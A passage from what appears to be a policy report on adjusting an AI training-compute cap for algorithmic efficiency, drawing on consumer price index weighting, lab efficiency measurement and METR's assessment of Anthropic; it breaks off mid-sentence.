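A cap would also narrow the gap between developers. If a leading laboratory trains transformers with 10^26 FLOP and a typical developer with 10^24, capping both at 10^24 would remove the laboratory's sixfold advantage from scale and leave only the advantage from its better methods. But a developer with only 10^22 FLOP would still gain less from the same method than one training at the cap.

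A better public dataset, by contrast, may help small developers more than large ones. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, suggest that careful data selection matters most to small models, which have little capacity to waste, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought mentions a study that also found data filtering less useful as compute increases.

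### Does scarce compute make developers more efficient?

A company with little compute has a strong reason to use it well. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers whether such companies can compensate for having a tenth of their rivals' compute. Failed experiments waste fewer resources when training runs are small, so a smaller company can take more risks with unusual methods. DeepSeek, for instance, developed a more efficient form of attention (the part of a transformer that relates words to one another) and a new algorithm for training reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with a very speculative 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1.

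Smaller organisations can also copy what others discover. A small academic team built a system similar to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within about seven months of AlphaFold 2's debut and with roughly half the compute. The team's system was less accurate, scoring about 80 on a scale where AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 was still more efficient.

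Rich companies, however, have an advantage in finding better methods, because the search takes a lot of compute. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, partly because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Rich companies can also pay researchers more. Epoch AI puts junior research salaries at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The transformer, the study of scaling laws and the first reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Large companies can also copy methods from small companies' papers.

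Epoch AI concludes that companies with less compute probably don't invent better methods faster, and that distillation is their best chance of catching up. It expects distillation to narrow a tenfold disadvantage but not close it. In the comparison by Mertens and colleagues, developers of smaller models tended to have higher compute factors, but the relationship was not statistically significant. The evidence on individual companies also conflicts. xAI comes first in the regression on large models, but Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 are probably inefficient for their size.

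The two cases partly involve different skills. Scarcity gives a developer reason to get good at reaching a known level of capability with less compute, while abundant compute helps it reach a new level. A cap meant to hold capability at a past level has to track the first skill, so the leading laboratory for this purpose isn't necessarily the richest company. A regulator can't assume it is a poor company either, because large companies also make small, cheap versions of their own models.

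A cap on single models would stop rich companies from testing methods in runs above the limit, but it wouldn't restrict how many smaller experiments they could run. Large companies would keep their advantage in running those experiments unless the law also restricted research, as the MIRI draft does.

### How fast efficiency is growing

The growth rule depends only on the reference group's rate of improvement, not on the gaps between developers. Research from 2026 has widened the range of estimates for that rate, mostly by adding lower ones.

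Patel and Han took published model recipes and public datasets representing each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models using combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests. Efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, compared with the threefold estimate by Ho and colleagues. Patel and Han give several reasons for their lower figure, including the small scale of their runs and their choice of recipes and tests.

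Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four earlier estimates and gets an efficiency gain equivalent to 2.5-fold a year. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the falling cost of running open models, because the aim is to find out how cheaply AI systems could do research. The other half is shared by three estimates of training efficiency, which range from 1.09-fold to 2.7-fold a year. The lowest counts only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale.

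| Estimate | Growth per year | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold (1.49–1.65) | Published recipes and public data in small runs, 2019–2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Known changes in model design, extrapolated to typical large runs, 2012–2023 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold (1.5–7.5) | A weighted mixture of training and running costs |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold (1.5–64) | Language models, 2012–2023 |
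| Mertens and colleagues | 3.5-fold (2.2–5.5) | Shared progress across 809 models, 2022–2025 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (2–50) | One author's judgement about all stages of training |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable. Patel and Han's is one standard deviation either way, Epoch AI's is an 80 per cent interval, and the range for Mertens and colleagues is calculated here from the standard error of the period effect.

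The rows also describe different reference groups. Patel and Han's rate comes closest to measuring published recipes, although they chose representative recipes and not necessarily the best of each year. The rate from Mertens and colleagues is nearer to typical practice, since most of their models are open and many come from small developers. No row isolates a leading laboratory, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, quotes a 2025 guess of "maybe ~4x/year" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The studies differ so much in scale, period and choice of test that the differences between 1.57, 3.5 and 4 may have little to do with who was training the models.

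Two sets of experiments suggest that a regulator who multiplied the efficiency gains from published improvements would get far too high an index. In both, multiplication overstated the combined gain almost threefold. Patel and Han found a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better models, which multiply to 44-fold, but using both together gave about 15-fold. Gundlach and colleagues tested several design changes whose separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the combined gain was 7.9-fold.

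Better measurements would help, particularly at more than one scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls for such measurements because existing estimates mostly assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in every run. For now, the uncertainty is large enough to outweigh the effect of many choices of reference group. At the bottom of Tadepalli's range, the growth rule would lower a cap of 10^24 FLOP to about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP after five years. At the top, the cap would fall to 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in under an hour.

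## How consumer price indices choose whose spending counts

Government statisticians face a similar problem when they measure inflation. Households buy different things, so prices rise faster for some than for others, but a law that adjusts pensions for inflation needs one figure. Somebody has to decide whose spending the figure describes and how much each household counts. Economists have studied these choices, but applying their results to AI developers takes some extra steps.

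### The American indices

A consumer price index measures the average change in the prices consumers pay. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects prices from shops and other sellers, sorts them into about 200 categories, such as men's suits or new cars, and works out how much prices have changed in each. It then averages these changes, weighting each category by its share of consumer spending.

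Those shares depend on whose spending BLS measures. According to *Consumer Price Index*, a chapter of the bureau's methods handbook, the headline index, CPI-U, covers all urban consumers, while CPI-W covers only urban wage earners and clerical workers. A household belongs to the CPI-W group if more than half its income comes from wage or clerical jobs and at least one member worked for 37 weeks or more of the past year. That excludes salaried professionals, the self-employed, the unemployed and households where everyone has retired.

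BLS also calculates a research index for Americans aged 62 and over (R-CPI-E) and a "chained" version of CPI-U that uses more recent spending data. In the table, the population share for the elderly index and the use of the chained index come from *Retirement Security* (2020), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

| Index | Whose spending sets the weights | Share of population | Main official use |
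|---|---|---|---|
| CPI-U | All urban consumers | Over 90% | Headline inflation figure |
| CPI-W | Urban wage earners and clerical workers | About 30% | Social Security and other federal pensions |
| R-CPI-E | Urban households with an older head or spouse | About 21% | None |
| Chained CPI-U | All urban consumers | Over 90% | Income tax brackets |

The odd entry is CPI-W, which sets the yearly increase in pensions although it leaves out most pensioners.

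### How pensions came to follow workers' spending

From 1913 to 1977 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) tracked the spending of only one group, urban wage earners and clerical workers. In 1972 Congress decided that Social Security benefits would rise automatically with prices from 1975. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2025) explains that the law mentioned only "the Consumer Price Index" because BLS produced no other. Congress therefore tied benefits to the prices of what those workers bought, though the law did not mention them.

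*Why does BLS provide both the CPI-W and CPI-U?* (Reed and Stewart, 2014) describes how BLS announced in April 1974 that it would replace the workers' index with one for all urban consumers. A review led by the economist George Stigler had recommended a broader population in 1961, and the new pension law meant that the index now affected many more people. Some union leaders and members of Congress objected. Several critics did not oppose a new index but wanted to keep the old one as well, because they feared that the broader index would represent low- and middle-income workers less well. Congress gave BLS extra money to publish both for at least three years.

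BLS therefore began publishing CPI-U in 1978 and kept the older index, now called CPI-W. The Social Security Administration had to choose between them and chose CPI-W. At first BLS collected a separate sample of prices for each index, but it stopped after 1980 because its budget had shrunk and the two indices had hardly differed. Since 1985 they have used the same prices and methods but different weights.

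Social Security increases are still linked to CPI-W. Revell's *Social Security recipients may get bigger benefit boost in 2027* (2026) reported forecasts of a 3.4 to 3.6 per cent increase, based on recent CPI-W figures. CBS News' *Social Security sets its 2027 COLA increase at 3.6%* reported the final figure as 3.6 per cent, for more than 75 million people.

In 1987 Congress told BLS to develop an index for pensioners themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *A Hypothetical Social Security Cost-of-Living Adjustment* (2024) compares this index with CPI-W. Between January 1985 and January 2024 CPI-W rose by about 188 per cent and the elderly index by 211 per cent, a gap due largely to older people's higher spending on health care. A benefit that had followed the elderly index throughout would have been about 8 per cent higher by the end, although the yearly difference averages only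 0.2 percentage points. For January 2025 the increase would have been 3.0 per cent instead of 2.5, an extra $9 a month for the average retired worker.

Federal agencies have considered using the elderly index but have not adopted it. BLS's *R-CPI-E Homepage* lists the index's weaknesses. The spending weights come from only about a fifth of the households in the urban survey. BLS adjusts how much each category counts but doesn't know what older people pay within each category. The prices come from shops and products that BLS picked to represent all urban consumers, so they may miss the places where older people shop, and they give too little weight to senior discounts.

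This history suggests that a law setting a training cap should name the reference group and say what happens if officials later revise or replace the index. A law that only told regulators to divide the cap by "training efficiency" would be as vague as the 1972 pension law. Whoever compiled the first index would choose the reference group, and developers that benefited from that choice would have a reason to resist any change.

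The other precaution is to measure small developers' efficiency directly. A regulator could instead imitate the elderly index by listing known training methods, estimating how much compute each saves, and weighting them by how many small developers use them. But that index would assume that a small developer saves as much from each method as a large one does, which is false if savings grow with the size of the training run, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer.

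### One dollar, one vote

After choosing which households a price index covers, statisticians must decide how much each one counts. In 1958 the British economist Sigbert Prais showed that the standard consumer price index equals an average of every household's own index, weighted by the household's total spending. Economists call this plutocratic weighting. A democratic index gives every household equal weight. Kokoski (2000), in *Alternative CPI aggregations*, describes the difference as "one dollar, one vote" against "one household-one vote".

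Suppose a rich household spends $8,000 a month, 10 per cent of it on food, and a poor household spends $2,000, 40 per cent of it on food. Food prices rise by 10 per cent and other prices don't change. The rich household's cost of living rises by 1 per cent and the poor household's by 4 per cent. The democratic index rises by the simple average, 2.5 per cent. The plutocratic index gives the rich household four times the poor household's weight, so it rises by 1.6 per cent.

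Ley (2005), in *Whose Inflation?*, derives a formula for the gap:

plutocratic index − democratic index = inequality × sum over goods of (slope × price change)

Inequality is the variance of household spending divided by the square of its mean. The slope for each good measures how its share of the budget changes as total spending rises relative to the mean. In the example, inequality is 0.36, the slope for food is −0.25 and the slope for everything else is +0.25. The gap is 0.36 × (−0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 0), or −0.9 percentage points, which matches the difference between 1.6 and 2.5.

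The gap disappears if all households spend the same amount, if rich and poor divide their budgets in the same way, or if all prices rise together. Otherwise, it appears only if the goods the rich favour rise in price faster or more slowly than the rest. Poor households could spend a far larger share of their budgets on food than rich ones for decades, and the two indices would still match as long as food prices rose at the average rate.

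The gap between the plutocratic and democratic indices can change sign because it depends on which prices move. Ley reports that in Spain, with the same household budget survey throughout, the plutocratic index rose 0.105 points more than the democratic one in 1993, 0.080 points less in 1994 and 0.125 points more in 1997. A long-run average can therefore understate how much the choice of index matters in a particular year.

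In the United States, the average gap is small. Martin (2025), in *Democratic Aggregation*, estimates that a democratic version of CPI-U would have risen 0.08 percentage points a year faster than the official index between December 2002 and June 2021, or about 1.5 per cent over the whole period. Kokoski's plutocratic index rose from 100 in 1987 to 138.0 in 1997, while the democratic index rose to 138.7.

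Martin finds a larger gap, 0.19 points a year, for the chained index, which uses monthly spending. An earlier version of the paper (Martin 2022) attributes much of this to cars and other expensive goods that people rarely buy. Suppose every household pays $1,000 in rent each month and one in a hundred also buys a $20,000 car. Cars make up 17 per cent of all spending that month, but households' average budget share for cars is only 1 per cent, because 99 in every hundred have a share of zero. Car prices would barely affect the democratic index, although all the households may use cars equally over the years. When Martin grouped households by income or spending before averaging, the gap fell to about 0.05 points.

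These estimates are probably too low for another reason. BLS does not know which household paid which price, so Martin had to assume that everyone in an area faces the same price changes within each category. Martin cites research showing that much of the difference in inflation between rich and poor arises within categories, because they buy different brands.

### Matching the average to its purpose

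The gap is small, but it reflects an odd choice of household. Deaton (1998) argues in *Getting Prices Right* that having to combine consumers with different incomes, tastes and needs into one index casts serious doubt on the idea of measuring "the" cost of living. Ley reports Deaton's estimate that the household whose budget best matched the American index in 1990 was at about the 75th percentile. An earlier estimate for Britain was the 71st percentile.

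*Whose Index?*, a chapter in a 2002 report by a National Research Council panel, argues that the right weights depend on what the index is for. When statisticians calculate gross domestic product, they convert total consumer spending into real output. Every dollar should count equally for that purpose, so plutocratic weights are correct. They are probably also closer to what the tax system needs. For pensions and for measuring the typical household's income, the panel prefers democratic weights. It finds it hard to imagine anyone deliberately setting public pensions by tracking households at the 75th percentile.

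At the time, every national statistical agency used plutocratic weights, which the panel attributed to the difficulty of collecting the data for anything else. A plutocratic index requires only total spending on each category, while a fully democratic one requires data on what each kind of household buys and the prices it pays.

Fisher (2005), in *Price Index Aggregation*, argues that neither average is satisfactory except in very special circumstances, and that the choice between them depends on value judgements about how income should be distributed. Pollak, in *The social cost of living index*, argues that a group's index requires some account of what the group as a whole prefers, just as a household's index depends on what the household prefers.

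The panel also warns that an index does not keep everybody's standard of living constant. At best it keeps some average constant, while some people gain and others lose. Similarly, a regulator who divides a training cap by an average of developers' efficiency would at best keep average effective compute constant, while it rose for some developers and fell for others.

### Two weighted averages of developers

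Imagine an industry with three developers. A does 70 per cent of all training compute and its efficiency grows fourfold in a year. B does 20 per cent and grows threefold, and C does 10 per cent and grows twofold. Plutocratic weighting would count each developer in proportion to its compute:

4^0.7 × 3^0.2 × 2^0.1 ≈ 3.5

Democratic weighting would count them equally:

(4 × 3 × 2)^(1/3) ≈ 2.9

Both are geometric means, which multiply the figures together where an ordinary average would add them. Martin also uses a geometric mean to build the democratic version of the chained index. A geometric mean suits efficiency because the regulator divides by the index. The regulator gets the same cap whether it averages the three growth rates first or calculates a cap for each developer and then averages the caps, whereas with ordinary averages the two results differ.

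The growth rule reduces an existing cap as fast as measured efficiency improves. Under this rule, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall after one year to about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP with compute weights and about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP with equal weights. If the growth rates and compute shares stayed the same for five years, the caps would fall to about 1.8 × 10^21 and 5.0 × 10^21 FLOP, so the equal-weighted cap would be 2.7 times as high.

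The next table compares how much effective compute each developer could lawfully put into a single model on the day the cap took effect and one year later.

| Developer | Compute share | Efficiency growth | Change with compute weights | Change with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 4-fold | +14% | +39% |
| B | 20% | 3-fold | −15% | +4% |
| C | 10% | 2-fold | −43% | −31% |

With compute weights, A gains a little and the others lose as a result. B and C lose less with equal weights, but A's most capable lawful model can then grow by more than a third in a year.

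Martin's formula for the gap between the two kinds of index carries over easily:

ln(compute-weighted index) − ln(equal-weighted index) = sum over developers of (compute share − 1 ÷ number of developers) × ln(efficiency growth)

In the example, the sum is 0.20, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.22. As with households, there is no gap if all developers have the same compute or improve at the same rate. The compute-weighted index is higher only if the developers with the most compute tend to improve fastest. If A's efficiency had doubled and C's had quadrupled, the compute-weighted index would be 2.3 and the equal-weighted index would still be 2.9, so compute weights would give the looser cap.

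It is hard to say which case is more realistic. The evidence on whether large developers have better methods than small ones is mixed, and it mostly concerns how efficient they are, not how fast each is improving. A regulator who chose compute weights to be strict could not be sure that they would make the cap stricter.

Equal weights also have a problem, because the result depends on how many organisations count as developers. Suppose eight small laboratories share the 10 per cent of compute that belonged to C, and each doubles its efficiency. The compute-weighted index stays at 3.5, but the equal-weighted index falls from 2.9 to 2.2, which raises the cap to 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP although no developer's methods have changed. Statisticians can use a census to define a household, but there is no agreed list of AI developers, and a company can register a new subsidiary in an afternoon.

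Weighting developers by compute also requires choosing a period over which to measure their shares. Large training runs, like car purchases, are infrequent. A developer might use most of its training compute for the year in three months, so quarterly shares would make it look dominant and then almost absent. Shares measured over a year or two would be steadier.

Changes in developers' shares of compute can also distort the index under the level rule, which sets the cap by dividing a fixed ceiling on effective compute by the reference group's current efficiency. If two developers with efficiencies of 4 and 1 each use half the compute, their compute-weighted geometric mean is 2. If the first developer's share then grows to 80 per cent, the mean rises to 3.0 and the cap falls by a third, even though neither developer has become more efficient or able to build a more capable model.

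BLS deals with a similar problem when new shops enter its sample. The National Academies explain that it links them in so that price differences between old and new shops do not count as inflation. A regulator could likewise measure each developer's improvement over the year, average the improvements using fixed shares, and multiply the yearly averages together. The shift in compute would then not change the cap.

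BLS treats CPI-U and CPI-W as final once published, because so many contracts and benefits depend on them that revisions would be costly. The chained index needs current spending data, which arrive late, so BLS revises it for up to a year. A compute-weighted index with current shares would have the same delay. If the regulator later revised the index upward, a developer might already have trained a model that the corrected cap would forbid. Using the previous year's shares would avoid the wait for current ones, though the efficiency figures might still need revision.

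### Where developers differ from households

A pension adjustment can work reasonably well if it is right on average. Some pensioners will get slightly more than they need and others slightly less, but the government can help the worst off in other ways. A cap meant to keep any model from passing a dangerous level of capability fails as soon as one developer's model passes that level, even if other developers' models are well below it.

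Neither average works for that purpose. Dividing the cap by 4, the growth factor of the fastest-improving developer, would hold A's effective compute constant and cut B's by a quarter and C's by half. Even that works only if no other developer was already ahead of A.

The National Academies' advice to start from the purpose still applies, and some regulatory purposes call for an average. An official who wants to know how much capability the whole industry gets from its chips should weight by compute, for the same reason that national accountants weight by spending. An official who wants to know how the cap affects an ordinary developer should weight developers equally or use the median. Averages may also be good enough for a reporting threshold, since officials can still examine models it misses. The choice depends largely on whether the danger comes from a single exceptional model or grows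 gradually with the number of capable ones. Scher and colleagues fear the first, so their cap would need to bind the most efficient developer.

Averages fall furthest behind the leading developer in a year when it makes a breakthrough. Suppose A's efficiency grows 16-fold in a year while B's grows threefold and C's twofold. A's permitted effective compute then grows 1.72-fold under the compute-weighted index (9.3) and 3.5-fold under the equal-weighted index (4.6).

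Ley describes a similar effect with pensions. A plutocratic index understates inflation for the poor when prices rise fastest for them, so benefits that mainly go to the poor increase too little just when they can least afford it. The benefits increase too much if prices rise more slowly for the poor than for others.

Statisticians sometimes also leave out unusual households. Ley notes that the British index excluded the top 4 per cent of the population by income, as well as pensioners who depended mainly on state benefits. This suits an index of ordinary spending, since a few very rich households can distort a plutocratic average. In a safety index, the same exclusion would remove the developers that the cap most needs to restrain. An extreme efficiency figure could still be a measurement error, so the regulator would have to investigate it before using or rejecting it.

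A regulator might want to copy one protection from Social Security, whose benefits do not fall when CPI-W falls. After prices dropped in 2009, the government paid no increase until 2012, when the index had passed its 2008 peak. The equivalent rule for a training cap would be that the cap never rises when the efficiency index falls. But estimates of training efficiency are less precise than CPI-W. If the efficiency index were too high one year, the rule would keep the cap too low until real efficiency caught up, and developers would needlessly lose effective compute in the meantime.

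Developers can also influence the index more than households can. A pensioner cannot noticeably change the price of bread or raise next year's benefit by shopping differently, whereas developers create the efficiency that the regulator measures. In the example, an extra 10 per cent on A's efficiency lowers the cap by about 6 per cent with compute weights and 3 per cent with equal weights, so A has a reason to understate its progress. The same gain by C lowers the compute-weighted cap by only about 1 per cent.

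Developers' improvements also spread. When one developer publishes a better method, others may become more efficient within months, whereas one family's skill at finding bargains does little for other families. Average efficiency therefore depends partly on what the leading developers choose to publish. An index includes a secret method only if someone measures the efficiency of the developer using it. Once the method is published, the index rises again as others adopt it, even though the most capable model anyone can build may be no better than before.

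The last difference is that the choice of weights changes measured American inflation by only about 0.08 percentage points a year, but changes the cap by 22 per cent in a year in the three-developer example. Estimates by Mertens and colleagues suggest that gaps in the level of efficiency could be even larger.

Price indices can diverge this much too, but only when prices are changing very fast. Ley's survey of past studies includes Argentina between 1989 and 1991, where annual inflation ranged from 220 to 10,781 per cent and the gap between plutocratic and democratic inflation ranged from 2.3 to 663 percentage points. The gap also grew with price changes in Kokoski's simulations, where each 10 per cent rise in the price of necessities, with other prices unchanged, raised the democratic index by about one point relative to the plutocratic one. Training efficiency that triples every year is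 growing by 200 per cent a year, so it resembles Argentine prices in those years more than American ones.

Measurement error is also much larger for training efficiency than for consumer prices. Ley puts the standard error of the annual American inflation rate at 0.06 to 0.1 percentage points, about the size of Martin's gap. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by far more than 2.9 differs from 3.5. For now, a regulator would probably gain more from better measurements than from a long debate about weights, but better measurements would not remove the weighting gap. BLS could stop collecting separate prices for CPI-W because the two indices had barely differed in three years, and a regulator of training compute should not expect to be able to do the same.

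## Indexing to a leading laboratory's private methods

A cap meant to keep every model below some level of capability has to hold for the developer that gets the most out of each operation. If developer j has training efficiency E_j, the loosest cap that keeps every developer within a ceiling K on effective compute is:

C = K ÷ highest E_j

Any looser cap lets the leading laboratory exceed the ceiling. In the running example, after two years a cap based on the best published recipe would let it reach 2.6 times the ceiling, and one based on typical practice would let it reach about seven times.

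This is an argument for the level rule, because the growth rule would hold the leading laboratory at its first-day level whether or not that level was safe.

The possibility that secret methods will spread is another reason to index the cap to the leading laboratory. An employee may take a method to a new job, a spy may steal it, or a rival may work it out independently. Under a cap based on the leading laboratory, a developer that acquires its methods can still reach only K. Under a cap based on typical practice, every developer that acquired them could go seven times over the ceiling until the regulator adjusted the cap.

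### What other developers lose

In the example, the median developer may at first build models with a quarter of the effective compute that the ceiling allows, but this share falls to about 6 per cent after five years. The developer makes its training 243 times as efficient over that period, yet the best model it may lawfully build gets worse every year. To prevent this decline, it would have to improve its efficiency fourfold a year, as the leading laboratory does, without seeing that laboratory's methods.

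None of the models given up by indexing the cap to a leading laboratory's private methods would have come near the ceiling. The only safety benefit of forbidding them is protection in case those methods leak.

After two years, the cap would also restrict small organisations, such as a university department with sixteen H100 chips, because of a discovery they can't read about. The department could hardly appeal, because the evidence would be another organisation's trade secret. A regulator could avoid this by giving each developer its own cap, though that would create other problems.

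### Measuring a private method

Leading companies rarely disclose how much compute they use, so outsiders can't work out a private method's efficiency from the finished model. An assessor has to compare the method directly with a fixed base-year method. This requires the laboratory's training data as well as its code, because better data may account for much of the recent gain in efficiency.

The MIRI draft would provide most of this access, since it opens the code and data of monitored runs to inspection. Scher and colleagues would also give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips at first. But the inspectors would be there to check that a run used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues would treat a novel method as evidence of forbidden research, so a laboratory that submitted a private method for measurement might be admitting a violation. A regulator who wanted honest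 figures under such a treaty would probably have to give some protection to methods that developers declare.

With access settled, the assessor trains models of several sizes with each method and gives them all the same tests. The base-year runs produce a curve of performance against compute. For each run with the private method, the assessor reads off the curve how much compute the base-year method would need to do equally well. Suppose the results are:

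| Compute with the private method (FLOP) | Compute with the base-year method for equal performance (FLOP) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 10^20 | 10 |
| 10^20 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 14 |
| 10^21 | 2 × 10^22 | 20 |

The six runs take about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP in total, or a little over two weeks on sixteen H100s, although tuning each method properly would take several times more. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* applies a similar comparison to a public contest, the NanoGPT SpeedRun, to measure how much entrants have reduced the compute needed to train a model to a fixed standard.

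The last step is to extrapolate the private method's efficiency to the largest run the law will allow. The cap is the compute C at which C multiplied by that efficiency equals the ceiling, 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency stays at 20 in larger runs, the cap is 5 × 10^22 FLOP. If it keeps rising 1.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, the cap is 3.0 × 10^22 FLOP, where efficiency reaches 33. In that case, an assessor who had tested only the smallest size and assumed a constant ratio would have set the cap at 10^23 FLOP, more than three times too high. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important savings do grow with scale, so assessors need to test several sizes.

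The private method's results have to be extrapolated only 30-fold, from 10^21 to 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The base-year curve has to extend to 10^24 FLOP, because the ceiling is defined there. The regulator could train one base-year model with that much compute before the cap takes effect, and would not need to repeat the run.

### Choosing the test and catching a bad run

One way to measure a model's performance is its pretraining loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen, after the main stage of training and before any later stages. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls this loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code, solve science problems and act as an assistant. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two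 OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had one of 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

An index based on pretraining loss would therefore miss some of the most valuable private methods. It might also encourage laboratories to develop more of them. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, and an index that ignored reinforcement learning would give them the same incentive. The matched runs should include both pretraining and reinforcement learning, count the compute used for both, and end with capability tests. Small models may gain less from reinforcement learning than large ones, though, which would make the extrapolation less certain.

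Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it varies with the training data and with the tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces for the model. Matched runs largely avoid this problem because the assessor can measure both methods' loss per character on the same passages.

A laboratory that wants a higher cap has a reason to make its method look less efficient than it is. It could submit last year's code, leave out its best data filter or choose poor settings for the run. The assessor can check by using the matched runs to predict how well the laboratory's latest large model should perform. If the real model is much better than predicted, the laboratory has probably held something back, or the extrapolation is wrong. The assessor can't rule out either possibility without going back into the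 code, so the check can flag a problem but can't replace the measurement.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

A regulator who wants to track the leading laboratory must first find out which laboratory leads. Measuring several laboratories and taking the highest result overstates the frontier, even when every measurement is honest, because the highest result is usually partly due to luck.

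If five laboratories have the same efficiency and the standard error of each estimate is a factor of two, the highest estimate will typically be about 2.2 times the true figure. The level rule would then set the cap at less than half the correct value. With ten laboratories, the highest estimate will typically be about 2.9 times the true figure. The problem shrinks if one laboratory is far ahead, because estimation error then seldom changes which laboratory ranks first.

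Under the growth rule, a steady overstatement cancels out. But if the regulator extended its survey from five equal laboratories to ten, the cap would fall by about 23 per cent even though no laboratory had improved.

MIRI's estimate of catch-up progress, 16- to 60-fold a year, may have a related weakness. It comes from lines drawn through models that set records for low training compute. Epoch AI estimated the compute figures, and a model is more likely to look like a record if its estimate is too low. If this error were constant, it would shift the lines without making them steeper. But if the number of models grows each year, the lowest estimate will tend to fall further below the true figure, making progress look faster than it is.

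The simplest remedy is to measure the apparent leader again with fresh runs and use only the new result, because the luck that put the laboratory first won't carry over. Regulators who want a safety margin would do better to lower K by a stated amount than to keep the overstatement, since its size would depend on how many laboratories they measured.

### An outside assessment of Anthropic

Nobody has measured a leading laboratory's training efficiency in this way for a regulator. The closest public example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of the change was due to AI.

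*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. According to METR's description, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the data included measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment, though *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that AI companies METR works with give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

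METR's study relied on records and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. A regulator who needed matched runs would want a legal right to them.

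METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4.

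Mowshowitz notes that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and argues that someone looking only at public models could still have explained the data as a single jump. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. A regulator tracking a leading laboratory would need the same kind of date, since an index based on public releases would miss any model the company did not release.

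Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress among the material that METR saw but could not describe. Those estimates are the part of the assessment closest to what an efficiency index needs. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

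Redactions are one reason to give outsiders access, and another is that company summaries can be unreliable. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the report's conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but thought its evidence was inadequate.

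### Why "twice as fast" is not an efficiency figure

METR measured how quickly benchmark scores rise each year, not training efficiency. Scores can rise because a company trains with more compute, its methods improve, or its models use more compute on each answer. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That suggests better methods played a large part, as a METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz says, but it doesn't give a number for the index.

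A hypothetical calculation shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Assume that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and that before the acceleration training compute grew fourfold a year and efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grew 12-fold a year. If scores start rising twice as fast, effective compute must grow 12^2, or 144-fold, a year. Training compute still grows fourfold, so efficiency must now grow 36-fold:

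efficiency growth = 12^2 ÷ 4 = 36

A regulator who read "twice as fast" as a doubling of efficiency growth would have used a figure of sixfold a year. If training compute had not been growing, the same doubling of pace would have raised efficiency growth from threefold to ninefold a year. When compute growth is included, METR's margin of uncertainty also becomes very wide. An acceleration of 1.3 implies efficiency growth of 6.3-fold a year, and an acceleration of 3 implies more than 400-fold.

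These are not estimates of Anthropic's efficiency. They assume, among other things, that none of the gain came from using more compute to produce answers. METR's data on compute and pretraining might have supported a proper estimate, and a regulator with similar access could try to make one.

### The reward for improving and the reward for hiding it

Developers will respond to any index that includes them. Suppose the index is a geometric average in which developer i has weight w, as in an index weighted by compute. The developer's permitted effective compute is:

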